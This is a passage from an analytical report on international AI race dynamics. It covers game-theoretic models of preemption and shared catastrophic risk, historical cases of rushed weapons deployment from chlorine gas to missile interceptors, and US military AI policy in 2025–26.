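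Choosing a threshold is hard. Pachocki favours common limits based partly on pretraining loss. According to Lorica's summary, Anthropic replied that companies would then have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, and could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

IFP's proposal shows that heavy use of AI does not always mean a race is accelerating. A laboratory that uses more chips to serve hospitals or office workers has fewer left to develop its next model. Military use could have the same effect only if it took enough chips. Dean and Larsen's hypothetical slowdown cuts research from 64 per cent of a company's compute to 20 per cent. For a fleet the size of OpenAI's at the end of 2025, this would free about 770,000 H100s. The most pessimistic estimate of the Pentagon's agentic work during the Iran war was 21,000 chips, so military use would have to grow about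 36-fold to absorb the freed chips. That growth would most plausibly come from hacking.

Each chip put to military use could slow research more than one put to commercial use, because military use brings the laboratories little money for new experiments and its chips are hard to move out of classified buildings.

The rival's reaction could easily cancel this effect. China might tolerate an American company serving more office workers, but it would have reason to answer a large American hacking campaign with more research of its own. China also could not confirm that the United States had slowed down. From outside, it might not be able to tell whether a secret data centre was being used to search for software flaws or to automate AI research. IFP wants new technology for verifying what data centres do, but classified military work is about the hardest case for it, because the owner cannot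 let foreign inspectors see the workload.

Defensive work fits the proposal best. IFP wants the NSA and other agencies to invest in resilience against cyberattacks. An agency can do this by using many chips to find and repair flaws in American software, which leaves fewer chips for research. If it publishes the repairs, other countries get some evidence of how it used the chips, and a rival that installs the repairs becomes safer too.

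## Does fear of a rival make states deploy before a system is ready?

In the switching-date model, only one state chose when to deploy, and its rival did nothing but catch up. A real rival also chooses when to deploy, and each state's best date depends on when it expects the other to deploy. Both can therefore deploy earlier than either would like. How much earlier depends mainly on how much the first to deploy gains over the second, and on whether one state can make a disaster less likely by waiting.

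### How preemption works

Economists worked out the basic logic for companies. *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) models two firms that can each adopt the same invention. Adoption gets cheaper the longer a firm waits, but a firm earns the most while it is the only adopter.

The same thing can happen between two states, A and B, that are developing the same kind of military AI. Suppose the system becomes more reliable every month until month 12, after which further delay does more harm than good. The first state to deploy, in month t, gets a payoff of 12 − (12 − t)²/8, and the other gets 4.

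| Month of first deployment | Benefit to the first state | Benefit to the second state |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 4 |
| 10 | 11.5 | 4 |
| 8 | 10 | 4 |
| 6 | 7.5 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 4 |

Month 12 is the best date for whoever goes first. But if A plans to deploy then, B would rather deploy in month 11 and get 11.9 than come second and get 4. A foresees this and prefers month 10, so B prefers month 9, and so on back to month 4, when going first no longer brings any advantage because both states get 4. The first state therefore deploys eight months before the system is at its best and gets a third of what it could have had.

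Both states here know the payoffs and reason correctly, but neither can commit to waiting. *The Timing of New Technology Adoption* (Hoppe, 2002) contrasts this result with an earlier model by Jennifer Reinganum, in which each firm had to fix its adoption date at the start. The first adopter kept its advantage in that model because its rival could not react by moving earlier. Fudenberg and Tirole also found an exception to their result, in which both firms may adopt late and together if the gain from going first is small enough.

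There is some evidence that companies behave this way. Hoppe cites a study of American daily newspapers in the 1960s, which found that those whose only competitor had closed were less likely to buy a new kind of printing press.

A race can also turn into a waiting contest if the second adopter learns from the first. In a model that Hoppe describes, nobody knows whether a technology works until somebody adopts it. Firms race if it will probably work, but below a certain probability each would rather let the other try it first. In the example above, if B could learn enough from A's mistakes to expect 13 instead of 4, neither would want to go first at any date. In one study of 50 markets, almost half of the pioneers did not survive. A state can learn a good deal from watching its rival's drones in a war, but very little from a hacking campaign it never notices, so preemption is more likely in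 hacking.

Many military uses of AI give a state little reason to go first. If Chinese analysts get a good tool for summarising reports in March, American analysts lose nothing by getting theirs in June. Hacking can be different, because two agencies may both know of the same flaw in a third country's network. Whichever uses it first may alert the defender and leave the other unable to use it.

### How a shared disaster can drop out of the decision

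A sufficiently terrible risk might be expected to stop a race. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it need not. In this model, two states race to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform every cognitive task a human can. The AGI is worth V and is safe with probability π. If it is unsafe, both states suffer damage D. The state that deploys first pays a cost I, and the other gets a share S of the value. Their payoffs are:

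- First state: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Second state: SπV − (1 − π)D

A state is indifferent between these positions when the two payoffs are equal. The expected damage, (1 − π)D, stands on both sides of that equation and cancels, which leaves

V = I / ((1 − 2S)π).

Once V is above this threshold, each state would rather deploy than let its rival do so, however large D is. A state deciding by itself would be more careful. It would deploy only if its own payoff was positive, which requires

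V > (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π).

Suppose an AGI has an 80 per cent chance of being safe, a disaster would do 200 in damage to each state, deployment costs 8 and the second state gets none of the benefit. Each state will then race to deploy once the AGI is worth more than 10, although a state without a rival would wait until it was worth more than 60. Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the "suicide region". At a value of 30, the first state can expect −24 and the second −40, so each prefers to go first, even though both would get zero if nobody deployed. Doubling the damage to 400 widens the region, because the upper threshold rises to 110 while the lower one stays at 10.

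Tan's racing condition leaves out the payoff of zero that both states would get if neither deployed, because the race has already begun and each state assumes the other will continue. If the rival is certain to deploy an equally dangerous system at about the same time, a state that holds back protects nobody, including itself. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a state that does not strike can expect to survive, so the damage still counts in the decision and makes both sides more cautious.

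In Tan's model, the first state becomes cautious again if it faces a penalty that the second does not. A regulator could, for example, make it post a large sum that it would forfeit by deploying without a safety certificate. The penalty has to be 2D, or 400 in the example, to make the first state as careful as somebody who counted both states' losses. Tan concedes that no state could post twice the cost of global ruin, but smaller penalties would still raise the threshold. The other remedy is to share the prize. In the example, the second state would have to receive about 45 per cent of it.

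A warning accident alone would not help much, because it only raises the estimate of D. It could even make matters worse if each state thinks it is the more careful one. Suppose a state believes its own AGI has an 80 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's has a 75 per cent chance. It then expects that going first would reduce the risk of disaster by five percentage points, which is worth 10 when D is 200. That exceeds the deployment cost of 8, so the state would deploy even if the AGI were otherwise worth nothing to it. Both states can believe that their own AGI is safer, though at least one must be wrong.

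The cancellation applies to much less of today's military AI than Tan's title suggests, because damage cancels only in disasters that also hit the rival, such as an accidental war or a cyberweapon that criminals steal and use against everyone. If a drone's software makes it attack its own side, the rival loses nothing, so the damage appears only in the first state's payoff and the threshold in the example is 60 instead of 10.

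### When stopping makes the rival stop

In January 2026, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said they would favour a pause if all their competitors paused too. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when two companies would actually pause, and notes that its model may also fit states. In the model, each company keeps improving its technology until it stops for good. Its profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. While the more advanced company is still improving its technology, there is a risk of a disaster that would permanently end both companies' profits. Once both have stopped, the risk is gone but the profits continue.

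The race has a limit if each company sees immediately when the other stops. A company gains from going further as long as the growth rate of its profits exceeds the rate at which disaster threatens. When the two rates are equal, it can stop, knowing that its rival will see this. The rival then faces the danger alone and gains no more from going on than from stopping, so it stops too.

One of the paper's examples shows how much later companies may stop when they face competition. If its unit of time is a year, progress raises a company's profits at a rate of 80 per cent a year when the companies are level, and 50 of those 80 points come from taking business from the rival. The rate of disaster starts at 20 per cent a year and grows as the technology advances. The companies stop after 3.5 years at the latest, while a monopolist would stop after about 1.9. If the rate of disaster starts at 40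 per cent instead, the companies' limit falls to 1.7 years. Unlike in Tan's model, a greater danger makes both sides stop sooner.

This result depends on each company being able to see that its rival has stopped. If that takes too long, a company that stops falls behind while its rival carries on, and the danger continues. Both may then race until a disaster happens. They may also do so if each thinks its rival is too likely to be the kind that never stops. Faster detection usually helps, but Fudenberg and Koh found that when trust is middling, a small improvement in detection hurts because it tempts each company to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself.

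In a second model, Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, let companies slow down and speed up again. Safety research advances at a steady speed g, where 1 is the fastest that a company can develop its AI. Disaster threatens only when the leading company's AI has got ahead of safety research. A company's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's. The outcome depends on the danger of racing, which the paper sums up in a single rate:

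- Below (1 − g)(α − β), both companies race, and they cannot sustain a joint slowdown.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, they may either race or keep pace with safety research, depending on what each expects of the other.
- Above (1 − g)α, racing regardless is no longer stable, but keeping pace with safety research is.

The two limits differ because a company loses less growth by slowing down if its rival does too. Slowing down alone reduces its growth at rate α, but if both slow down, each gets β back because its rival advances less. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the limit is 0.5 when both slow down and 1 when only one does. If safety research runs at 0.9 of the maximum speed (g = 0.9), the limits fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so a much smaller danger is enough to support restraint.

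The second model also covers AI that a company has built but not yet released. Its rival cannot see this AI, so a company that breaks a tacit agreement can build a lead before the rival responds. At intermediate levels of danger, the companies can sustain restraint only if this delay is short enough. With the same values as above, heavy discounting (r = 3) and a constant danger of 0.9, the longest delay that allows restraint is about 0.6 units of time, or seven months if the unit is a year. With a danger of 0.6, it is only about one month. Classified military systems may stay hidden for much longer.

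### Acceleration as a prisoner's dilemma

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), published by the American research organisation RAND, models the choice of whether to hurry, without the timing. Two countries each choose steady or accelerated development, and one of them is certain to build AGI. The winner receives a value of A and the loser B. If either country accelerates, both values fall by c, which stands for the risk of catastrophe. If only one accelerates, the other wins with probability x, which is below one half.

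Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.2. The table shows what the countries can expect with a low and a high shared cost.

| | Shared cost of 10 | Shared cost of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Both develop steadily | 60 each | 60 each |
| Only one accelerates | 74 for that country, 26 for the other | 44 for that country, −4 for the other |
| Both accelerate | 50 each | 20 each |

With a cost of 10, each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, and both end up with 50 instead of 60. This is a prisoner's dilemma. With a cost of 40, a country that expects steady development from its rival prefers 60 to 44 and develops steadily too. But if it expects its rival to accelerate, it prefers 20 to −4 and also accelerates. The countries then face a problem of coordination, and either outcome can last. In general, the prisoner's dilemma arises when

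(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

The left-hand side is 24 in the example, so a country whose rival accelerates gains 24 by doing the same. The gain is the same whether the shared cost is 10 or 40, because the country bears that cost either way. Tan's cancellation also occurs in this model, but only when the rival is already racing; otherwise, the full shared cost reduces the gain from accelerating.

Repeating the choice can make cooperation stable even at the low cost. Suppose that each round has a 90 per cent chance of ending without anyone building AGI, and that the countries earn something from their AI in the meantime. Steady development is then stable if it earns a country at least 1.6 more per round than accelerating alone would. If the chance is only 50 per cent, it has to earn at least 14 more. Restraint therefore becomes harder to sustain as both sides come to believe that AGI is near.

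### Deploying a system before understanding it

The models so far mostly concern how quickly to develop AI. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), deals more directly with states that deploy a technology before they have mastered it. Two states learn about a risky technology at random intervals. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most capable version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A state that reaches the top level of knowledge can deploy without risk. The payoff is 0 for winning, −*e* for losing, and −1 for both states if there is a disaster, where *e* is called *enmity*. Losing is always less bad than a disaster.

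Even quite low enmity can lead states to deploy early. Suppose two states are level and knowledge grows slowly. Each attempt with the weaker version has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster and a 50 per cent chance of ending the race, so a state that keeps trying until the race ends has a 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster. If both states instead wait until one masters the technology, each has a 50 per cent chance of losing. They will therefore hold back only if they think losing is at most a twenty-fifth as bad as a disaster.

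Making the technology safer can increase the overall risk of disaster. In one of the draft's examples, with enmity at 0.3 and one state ahead, both states wait if the most capable version has more than a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster. If the chance falls below about 17 per cent, both deploy that version immediately. An improvement from 21 to 16 per cent could therefore raise the overall risk. Further improvements reduce it, because both states are already deploying the most capable version and cannot become any more reckless.

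A race can be more dangerous when one state is behind than when the two are close. The state that is behind may give up if it has little chance of winning. But if it strongly fears losing and its weaker technology works fairly well, it will take more risks, then become more careful if it catches up. Stafford and colleagues found similar patterns when an accident harms only the state that causes it. So for ordinary weapons, where Tan's cancellation fails, fear of losing can be enough to make a state deploy an unready system.

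### The case that self-interest supports a moratorium

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a much more hopeful conclusion about superintelligence. In its model, two states each choose whether to race or pause. A safe win is worth 1 and, if the winner takes everything, a safe loss is worth 0. If a racing state wins, there is a 15 per cent chance that it loses control of its system, a disaster that lowers both states' payoffs by C. A pausing state is less likely to win, but if it does, there is no disaster.

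For two equally capable states that are fairly sure superintelligence is possible, the model's formulas give these results:

- If C is below about 1.6, both race.
- If C is between 1.6 and 8.9, each will pause if it expects the other to pause.
- If C is above 8.9, each will pause even if the other races.

At C = 10, for example, a state facing a racing rival has an expected payoff of about −1.08 if it races and −1.04 if it pauses. Pausing cuts its chance of winning from 50 to 18 per cent, but it also cuts the chance of disaster from 15 to about 12 per cent, and with C this large the lower chance of disaster matters slightly more.

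The models differ in what they assume about the effect of one state's restraint. In Tan's model, it does not reduce the danger, because the rival will deploy anyway. In RAND's, restraint reduces the danger only if both countries choose it. In *Racing to Ruin*, one state's restraint works because the rival sees it and responds. Roussel and colleagues assume that a state reduces the danger by pausing even if its rival takes no notice. Whether this is right depends on the paused state's chance of still winning the race. Critics of a moratorium would say that it has almost none, and in that case the Roussel model behaves much like Tan's.

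Unequal states are harder to keep in a moratorium. Once C exceeds about 1.4, a leader that would win 88 per cent of races on equal terms is willing to pause even if its rival keeps racing. The rival will not pause until C exceeds about 3.6. Between those values, the leader pauses and the rival tries to overtake it.

The paper has only thin evidence that governments are moving towards higher values of C, mostly open letters, opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments founded in 2023 and 2024. These show that people worry about losing control of AI, but not that any government thinks such a loss would be at least 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good. American officials who answered calls for a slowdown with "What about China?" were reasoning as if C were lower, or as if their own restraint would change nothing.

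### What the models leave out

All these models have two players or begin with two. Some results still hold with more. Tan's damage term cancels between any pair of states, and the argument in *Racing to Ruin* extends to several companies if each can see the others stop. But Roussel and colleagues expect additional states to make a moratorium less stable, and Fudenberg and Tirole found that with more than two firms, preemption no longer makes everyone's payoff equal.

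The models also treat a state as one decision-maker. Roussel and colleagues point out that an American government faces an election every four years, so it may care more about a success before the vote than a safer system after it. A state may also fail to act on its best plan because its agencies disagree, as the White House and the Pentagon did over Anthropic. Domestic politics can therefore speed up or delay deployment, whether or not the state has a foreign rival.

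In most of the models, deployment is a single, irreversible act. Stafford and colleagues allow a weaker version, and *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* allows any speed between a pause and a sprint. Real armed forces can also try a system in one headquarters, watch for errors and withdraw it. This weakens the case for preemption, because a state can prepare to deploy quickly without committing to do so. This flexibility matters less for a cyberattack, which a state cannot take back.

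The most serious omission from RAND's model is probably false beliefs about the rival. The model assumes that both countries know the payoffs and agree on the risks. In the example at the start of this section, a state with no competitor would wait until month 12 and get a benefit of 12. If it wrongly believes it has a competitor, it deploys in month 4 and gets only 4, losing two-thirds of the benefit. Abraham and colleagues mention evidence that the United States may be concentrating on the most advanced models and China on spreading their use. If so, each could be hurrying to preempt a move that the other is not planning.

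### Verification, commitment and the talks of 2026

Verification would let each side check what the other is doing, and a binding commitment would stop a side from changing its mind, but neither helps in every model.

| Model | What verification would change | What a binding commitment would change |
|---|---|---|
| Fudenberg and Tirole | Little, since the firms already observe each other | The first adopter could wait for its best date |
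| Tan | Calms a state whose rival is far behind, but may set off a sprint near the end | Restores caution if it shares the prize or penalises unsafe deployment |
| *Racing to Ruin* | Quick detection rules out an endless race if both sides are known to be rational | Removes the need to trust that the rival will stop |
| *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* | Can make restraint stable at intermediate danger | Helps at intermediate danger; at low danger both sides would rather race |
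| Abraham and colleagues | Helps when the shared cost is high, or when the choice repeats | Solves the one-off prisoner's dilemma |
| Stafford and colleagues | Uncertain: sharing knowledge can calm a laggard or enable it to compete | A ban on deployment before mastery would remove the risk |
| Roussel and colleagues | Matters most when each state will pause only if the other does | Could hold a laggard to a pause that it would otherwise break |

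Verification alone is least useful where the first state to deploy gains the most. Tan expects that a state will rush out an unsafe system if it sees its rival about to win, and therefore recommends combining inspections with a promise that the winner will share the gains. Such a promise is hard to enforce because the winner would be strong enough to break it, as Powell argued about rising states.

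American-Chinese talks in 2026 do not appear to have produced a binding limit on deploying military AI or a way to verify one. In January, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh recount that the AI workers who later called for a slowdown wanted an international effort to develop the tools for it, which evidently did not yet exist in their view. Until those tools exist, each government has to guess how close its rival is to deployment, so models in which restraint depends on seeing the other side stop give it little reassurance.

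## What did states do with short leads in earlier weapons races?

Governments have had to decide when to deploy weapons with much less information than the models of preemption assume, in which the payoffs are known and there is a best date. Germany released chlorine gas in 1915, Britain sent tanks into battle in 1916 and the United States put missile interceptors into silos in 2004, each before the weapon was mature or available in large numbers. From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, but it did not use them against the Soviet Union.

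### Chlorine at Ypres, April 1915

By the autumn of 1914, neither side could break through the other's trenches on the Western Front. In September a German staff officer, probably Max Bauer, suggested trying chemical weapons. In January 1915 the German army fired 18,000 tear gas shells at the Russians, but the attack failed in the cold. The chemist Fritz Haber pressed the army to try chlorine, which the wind would carry from cylinders into the enemy's trenches.

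German troops opened the cylinders near Ypres, in Belgium, on 22 April. According to Chemins de mémoire's *The massive use of poison gas*, a French government account, more than 5,800 cylinders held 150 tonnes of chlorine along seven to eight kilometres of front. The defenders panicked, and the Germans captured over 1,800 prisoners and 51 guns. But the Germans had only a couple of brigades to send through the gap. Erich von Falkenhayn, who commanded the German army, later admitted that the reserves they needed were not ready.

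Historians explain the missing reserves in different ways. Robson, in *War 1915*, describes the attack as a test of the gas and cover for moving eleven divisions to the Russian front, so a breakthrough was never the aim. According to EBSCO, the army had set reserves aside for Ypres but sent them east after the weather repeatedly delayed the attack. On either account, the army did not expect a large success, so it went ahead knowing that it could not exploit one.

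Some German officers foresaw that the advantage would be brief. Crown Prince Rupprecht of Bavaria worried that the Allies would copy the weapon and gain more from it, since the wind on that front usually blew from the west. Haber's biographer Szöllösi-Janze recounts that the British commander, Sir John French, asked London for similar weapons less than 24 hours after the attack. Harold Hartley, a British gas officer, wrote that British troops had protection within three weeks. The British army issued 2.5 million improved gas hoods in June and released its own chlorine at Loos on 25 September, five months after Ypres. Britain made 150 of the war's 220 gas-cloud attacks, while Germany made 50.

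The British were in a hurry too. At Loos their chief gas officer noted that the wind was very unfavourable, but the battle went ahead because France had demanded the offensive and the generals had already postponed it several times. Some of the gas lingered around the British trenches, where it caused 2,639 casualties and seven deaths in three days.

If Germany had waited, it could have attacked with more gas, a deadlier gas and enough troops to follow it. Hartley thought the Germans had made "almost every possible mistake". They chose a gas that was easy to protect against and released small amounts of it on narrow fronts. By December they were using phosgene, which is more lethal. The scholar Julian Perry Robinson also argued that Germany wasted the strategic potential of gas at Ypres. The historian L. F. Haber, the chemist's son, thought gas had less potential, and judged it a failure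 over the whole war because respirators reduced its effect.

Waiting also risked discovery, which the critics tend to overlook. The cylinders sat in front-line trenches for days until the wind was right, and the British knew about them several days before the attack. The British did little because they assumed the attack would fail, but Germany could not count on them to keep making that mistake for another eight months.

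Using gas early did not take resources away from research. By September 1917 the budget of Haber's institute was 50 times its peacetime level, according to Szöllösi-Janze, and the institute employed some 2,000 people. Germany lost the advantage of surprise by using gas at Ypres, but the attack also helped persuade the army to fund more work in chemistry.

### Tanks on the Somme, September 1916

The British army secretly developed the tank to cross trenches under fire. Crews received their first machines in June 1916. By the end of July, according to the National Army Museum, General Sir Douglas Haig had decided to send the first group to the Somme. *The Battle of Flers-Courcelette, 1916* records that twelve divisions attacked there on 15 September, on a 12-kilometre front, with all 49 tanks the army had.

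Several people had wanted to wait until there were more tanks. The Tank Museum's *Tanks at Flers* says that Haig's own staff argued for holding them back until there were enough for a mass attack. Winston Churchill, who had championed the tank, wanted about a thousand for one great surprise battle, according to a contemporary quoted in Spartacus Educational's *Tank Development*. Ernest Swinton, the officer who had proposed the tank, objected that there were too few and that the crews needed more training. Weapons and Warfare reports that the army overruled him and then replaced him.

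Haig's motives are less clear. The Tank Museum describes him as confident in the tank and eager to use it. Spartacus Educational says he doubted its value and turned to it only after the Somme offensive had failed to break through. Cooper, in *Haig's War Diaries*, quotes a letter in which General Sir William Robertson, the army's chief in London, called the tanks a "somewhat desperate innovation". Neither account suggests that Haig, who had a battle to win and tanks available, was racing to use them before Germany did.

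The tanks were not ready, and about a third of them broke down or got stuck before reaching their starting positions. Most of Haig's immediate subordinates had not heard of tanks until the month before, according to an article from Oxford University Press. The attack took the village of Flers but did not break the German line. Roads to the Great War's *Not Well Regarded* (2019) notes that most historians of the battle are quite critical of what the tanks achieved.

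People have argued about this decision for more than a century. Critics, including Churchill, thought Haig had wasted the surprise. Haig's defenders answer that nobody yet knew how to coordinate tanks with infantry, artillery and aircraft, and that armies could learn this only by trial and error.

The defenders are more persuasive about tactics than about machinery. The army could have learned on a training ground that the engines failed and that the wheeled steering tail, which the designers dropped from the next models, was not worth having. It is much harder to see how an exercise could have taught infantry and tank crews to work together under shellfire.

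Germany knew about tanks from then on, as the critics say, but Britain lost less by this than they feared. German tanks did not fight until March 1918, a year and a half later, and Germany built only about 20 of its main type. Britain could still surprise the Germans with the time, place and size of an attack. At Cambrai in November 1917, it attacked with more than 370 fighting tanks and without the usual long bombardment, which would have given the plan away. The tanks broke deep into the German defences on the first day, although the Germans soon recovered most of the ground.

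Churchill's thousand tanks also might not have existed without the first attack. The government's early order was for only 100, and Haig asked for 1,000 more within days of the battle.

### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The American monopoly on atomic weapons lasted four years, much less time than American officials had expected. As late as 1949, the Central Intelligence Agency thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. The Soviet Union tested one in August 1949, far sooner than Washington had thought possible, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *NSC-68 and the Dawn of the Cold War*.

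For most of that time the United States had very few bombs. In September 1945 the air force asked for at least 123 and ideally 466, but there was material for only one or two. American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002) reports that in 1946 the stockpile held fewer than a dozen cores, the part containing the nuclear explosive. Planners thought they would need about 400 bombs to defeat the Soviet Union. The armed forces also lacked the teams to assemble the few they had. In April 1947 there were probably enough parts for seven bombs, none of them fully assembled. President Truman learned the true figures that year, and someone in the room later recalled that he "looked grim and gray".

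The United States mostly used its lead in nuclear weapons for development. Its standard bomb was too big and heavy, awkwardly shaped, and slow to assemble. Engineers designed a core that combined scarce plutonium with more plentiful uranium. After tests in the Pacific in the spring of 1948, the country could double its small stockpile. According to official figures, it had 13 warheads in 1947 and 170 in 1949, still less than half of what planners had wanted. The stockpile peaked at 31,255 in 1967, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*, long after the American monopoly had ended.

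The United States used the atomic bomb for bargaining when it still had few of them. During the Berlin blockade of 1948, Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain. A B-29 had bombed Hiroshima, but the ones sent to Britain could not carry atomic weapons. The deployment worked as a threat only to the extent that Soviet leaders did not know this or did not want to find out.

Some Americans wanted to go further and attack the Soviet Union before it could build bombs of its own. The historian Gentile writes that the idea of preventive war became widespread after 1945 and influenced military planning. Its supporters were often cryptic because attacking first went against a powerful American ideal. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, gave a public speech in favour of going to war for the sake of peace, and the government disowned the speech.

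The official reasons for rejecting the idea were partly practical. In January 1950 Truman ordered a review of strategy in response to the Soviet bomb, which led to the National Security Council's *NSC 68* (1950). It concluded that atomic attacks alone would not force the Soviet Union to surrender, and that Soviet forces could still overrun most of Europe and Asia. It also said that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant.

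Moral objections and a shortage of bombs both weighed against a US attack on the Soviet Union, so the case can't show which mattered more. A president with 400 working bombs in 1946 would have faced only the moral objection. The United States still did not attack in the early 1950s, when it had many more bombs, which suggests that scarcity was not the whole explanation, although by then the Soviet Union could have retaliated with a few bombs of its own.

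### Missile interceptors in 2004

In December 2002 President George W. Bush ordered the Pentagon to begin deploying defences against long-range missiles in 2004. The United States wanted some protection in place before states such as North Korea could threaten American cities, so it was deploying as insurance rather than to exploit an advantage before it vanished. The White House's directive, *National Policy on Ballistic Missile Defense* (2002), described the first systems as a "starting point" for better ones. Bush called them modest in his *Statement Announcing a National Missile Defense Initiative* (2002).

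The main system launches an interceptor from a silo in Alaska or California. In space, the interceptor releases a *kill vehicle*, which must find and collide with the incoming warhead. Eight interceptors were in place at the end of 2004, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Missile Defense*. This version did not hit a target in a test until 2006. The head of the Missile Defense Agency later told Congress that the interceptors in the field were "more akin to prototypes".

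The agency met the deadline through *concurrency*, which means starting to produce a weapon while still developing it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, had warned in 2003 that the deadline could harm the programme in the long run. GAO's *Missile Defense* (2012) treats some overlap as reasonable, such as ordering slow-to-make materials early. Starting production before tests have confirmed the design is dangerous, because any fault the tests then reveal is already in the finished weapons, and managers feel pressure to keep the factory running despite the fault.

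The second version of the interceptor shows how this happened. The agency approved production in 2004, before it had finished developing the first version. It had taken delivery of 12 by the time both of the new version's flight tests failed, in January and December 2010. In the first test, a worker had left out a small piece of locking wire. The second exposed a flaw in the design of the guidance unit, which tests on the ground could not reproduce. The agency had originally expected to prove the new version with a single flight for $236 million. GAO set out how the bill grew:

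| Step | Cost ($ million) |
|---|---|
| First attempt to hit a target (failed) | 236 |
| Second attempt (failed) | 240 |
| Flight of the new design without a target | 141 |
| Third attempt, as then planned | 269 |
| Investigation of the failures | 91 |
| Total (rounded) | 976 |

The tests had used two of the 12 interceptors. Repairing the other ten would cost about $18 million each, or $180 million in total. GAO expected the design to be confirmed more than nine years after the decision to produce it.

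Concurrency did not cause all of these costs. If the agency had tested the design before producing it, the design would still have failed, and engineers would still have had to investigate, redesign and fly again. The clearest costs of the overlap are the repairs and the disruption of halting a production line. Even if all $740 million of extra testing is included, the total is $920 million, under 2 per cent of the roughly $53 billion that the Pentagon spent on the system over 25 years, according to GAO's *Missile Defense* (2020). The comparison excludes repairs to the first version, which cost $14 million to $24 million per interceptor.

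Not knowing how well the system would work may have been the more serious problem. For over a decade, the Pentagon's test office reported that there had been too little testing to quantify this. Commanders therefore had interceptors ready to launch without knowing how many to fire at each warhead. If an attack had come in 2005, an unreliable interceptor would probably still have been better than none. But North Korea did not test its first long-range missiles until 2017, as Scientific American's *We Can’t Count on Missile Defense to Defeat Incoming Nukes* notes, so in hindsight there were 13 years in which to test the system.

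The system has improved since. DOT&E's *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, the test office's assessment for fiscal year 2025, finds that it can defend the country against a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures. But the American Physical Society, an independent group of physicists, does not expect a robust defence against more than the simplest attacks within 15 years, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome*. The Missile Defense Agency rejected a similar conclusion from the society in 2022 and pointed to recent successful tests, according to Breaking Defense's *No US missile defense system proven capable against realistic ICBM threats* (2022).

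Deadlines have continued to shape the programme. The Pentagon cancelled a replacement kill vehicle in 2019 because of technical faults that experts had repeatedly warned about. Defense News' *Next-gen homeland defense interceptor plans are risky, watchdog says* (2024) reported that the agency planned to overlap design and production again for the next interceptor, while Congress pressed for delivery before 2028.

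### What the cases share

In all three rushed cases, the timing of deployment had little to do with whether the weapon was ready. Germany attacked while it was moving troops east, Haig was in the middle of an offensive, and the Missile Defense Agency had a presidential deadline. Fear of preemption visibly contributed only to Germany's decision to use gas. An ongoing war or a politician's announced deadline can rush a weapon into service just as effectively.

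Gas and tanks both attracted more money and people after their first battles, so early use did not always take resources from development. But with the interceptors, the agency paid for its investigation partly by delaying upgrades and new production. Whether a government loses research by deploying early seems to depend on whether its budget is fixed and how much it has to repair.

AI software avoids some of the costs that states faced in these cases. Britain had to build every tank, but an army can copy a trained model almost for free and is limited mainly by the chips to run it. A developer can also correct a model once and send the new version to every user, whereas each faulty interceptor needed an $18 million repair. A small early trial is cheaper with software than it was with tanks, and developers can apply its lessons to the next version sooner. These advantages shrink when the software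 is part of a drone or a missile, because a better model cannot fix a weak motor or a poor camera.

The speed of software also helps the other side. Britain took about two months to get improved gas hoods to its troops, but a company can send out a software fix in days. Identical copies of a model also share the same weaknesses, so an enemy who learns to fool one may be able to fool them all.

Four hand-picked cases cannot show how often states rush to deploy weapons. Gas, tanks and the interceptors are well known partly because they went into service early and people argued about the results. Weapons that a state held back attract less attention. In the Second World War, for example, Germany had nerve gases that its enemies lacked and never used them in battle. To measure how common rushing is, historians would need a list of all the weapons that gave one side a temporary lead, including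 those never used, and a record of how ready each one was at first use. Even then, they would probably miss some rushed weapons that worked, because successes seldom lead to an inquiry.

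## How has the United States sped up military AI since 2025?

American military AI has faced deadlines and war, the same pressures that rushed earlier weapons into service. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set deadlines for putting new models to use, and the war with Iran began the next month. Congress has moved more slowly and has not yet funded most of what the Pentagon wants to build.

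In July 2025 the White House published an AI Action Plan that called for more computing infrastructure. That year the Pentagon also gave four AI companies contracts worth up to $200 million each. In December the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its staff access to commercial models, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*.

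### The memorandum of January 2026

Hegseth turned this activity into orders in the Department of War's strategy memorandum of 9 January. He argues that "speed wins" in a long race, so officials must treat moving too slowly as more dangerous than "imperfect alignment".

In AI research, *alignment* means getting a system to behave as its makers and users intend. Hegseth did not define the word or estimate either risk. He applied his judgement both to models that draft letters and to software that helps plan strikes. It is easy to defend for letters, since somebody will read them before they go out, but much harder to defend for strike planning.

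Hegseth described a race with no end in sight and gave no date by which China would catch up, so his argument is also not quite the same as the argument from a closing window. If leads keep appearing and vanishing, an armed force most needs the ability to adopt each new model quickly, and most of his orders are meant to build that ability.

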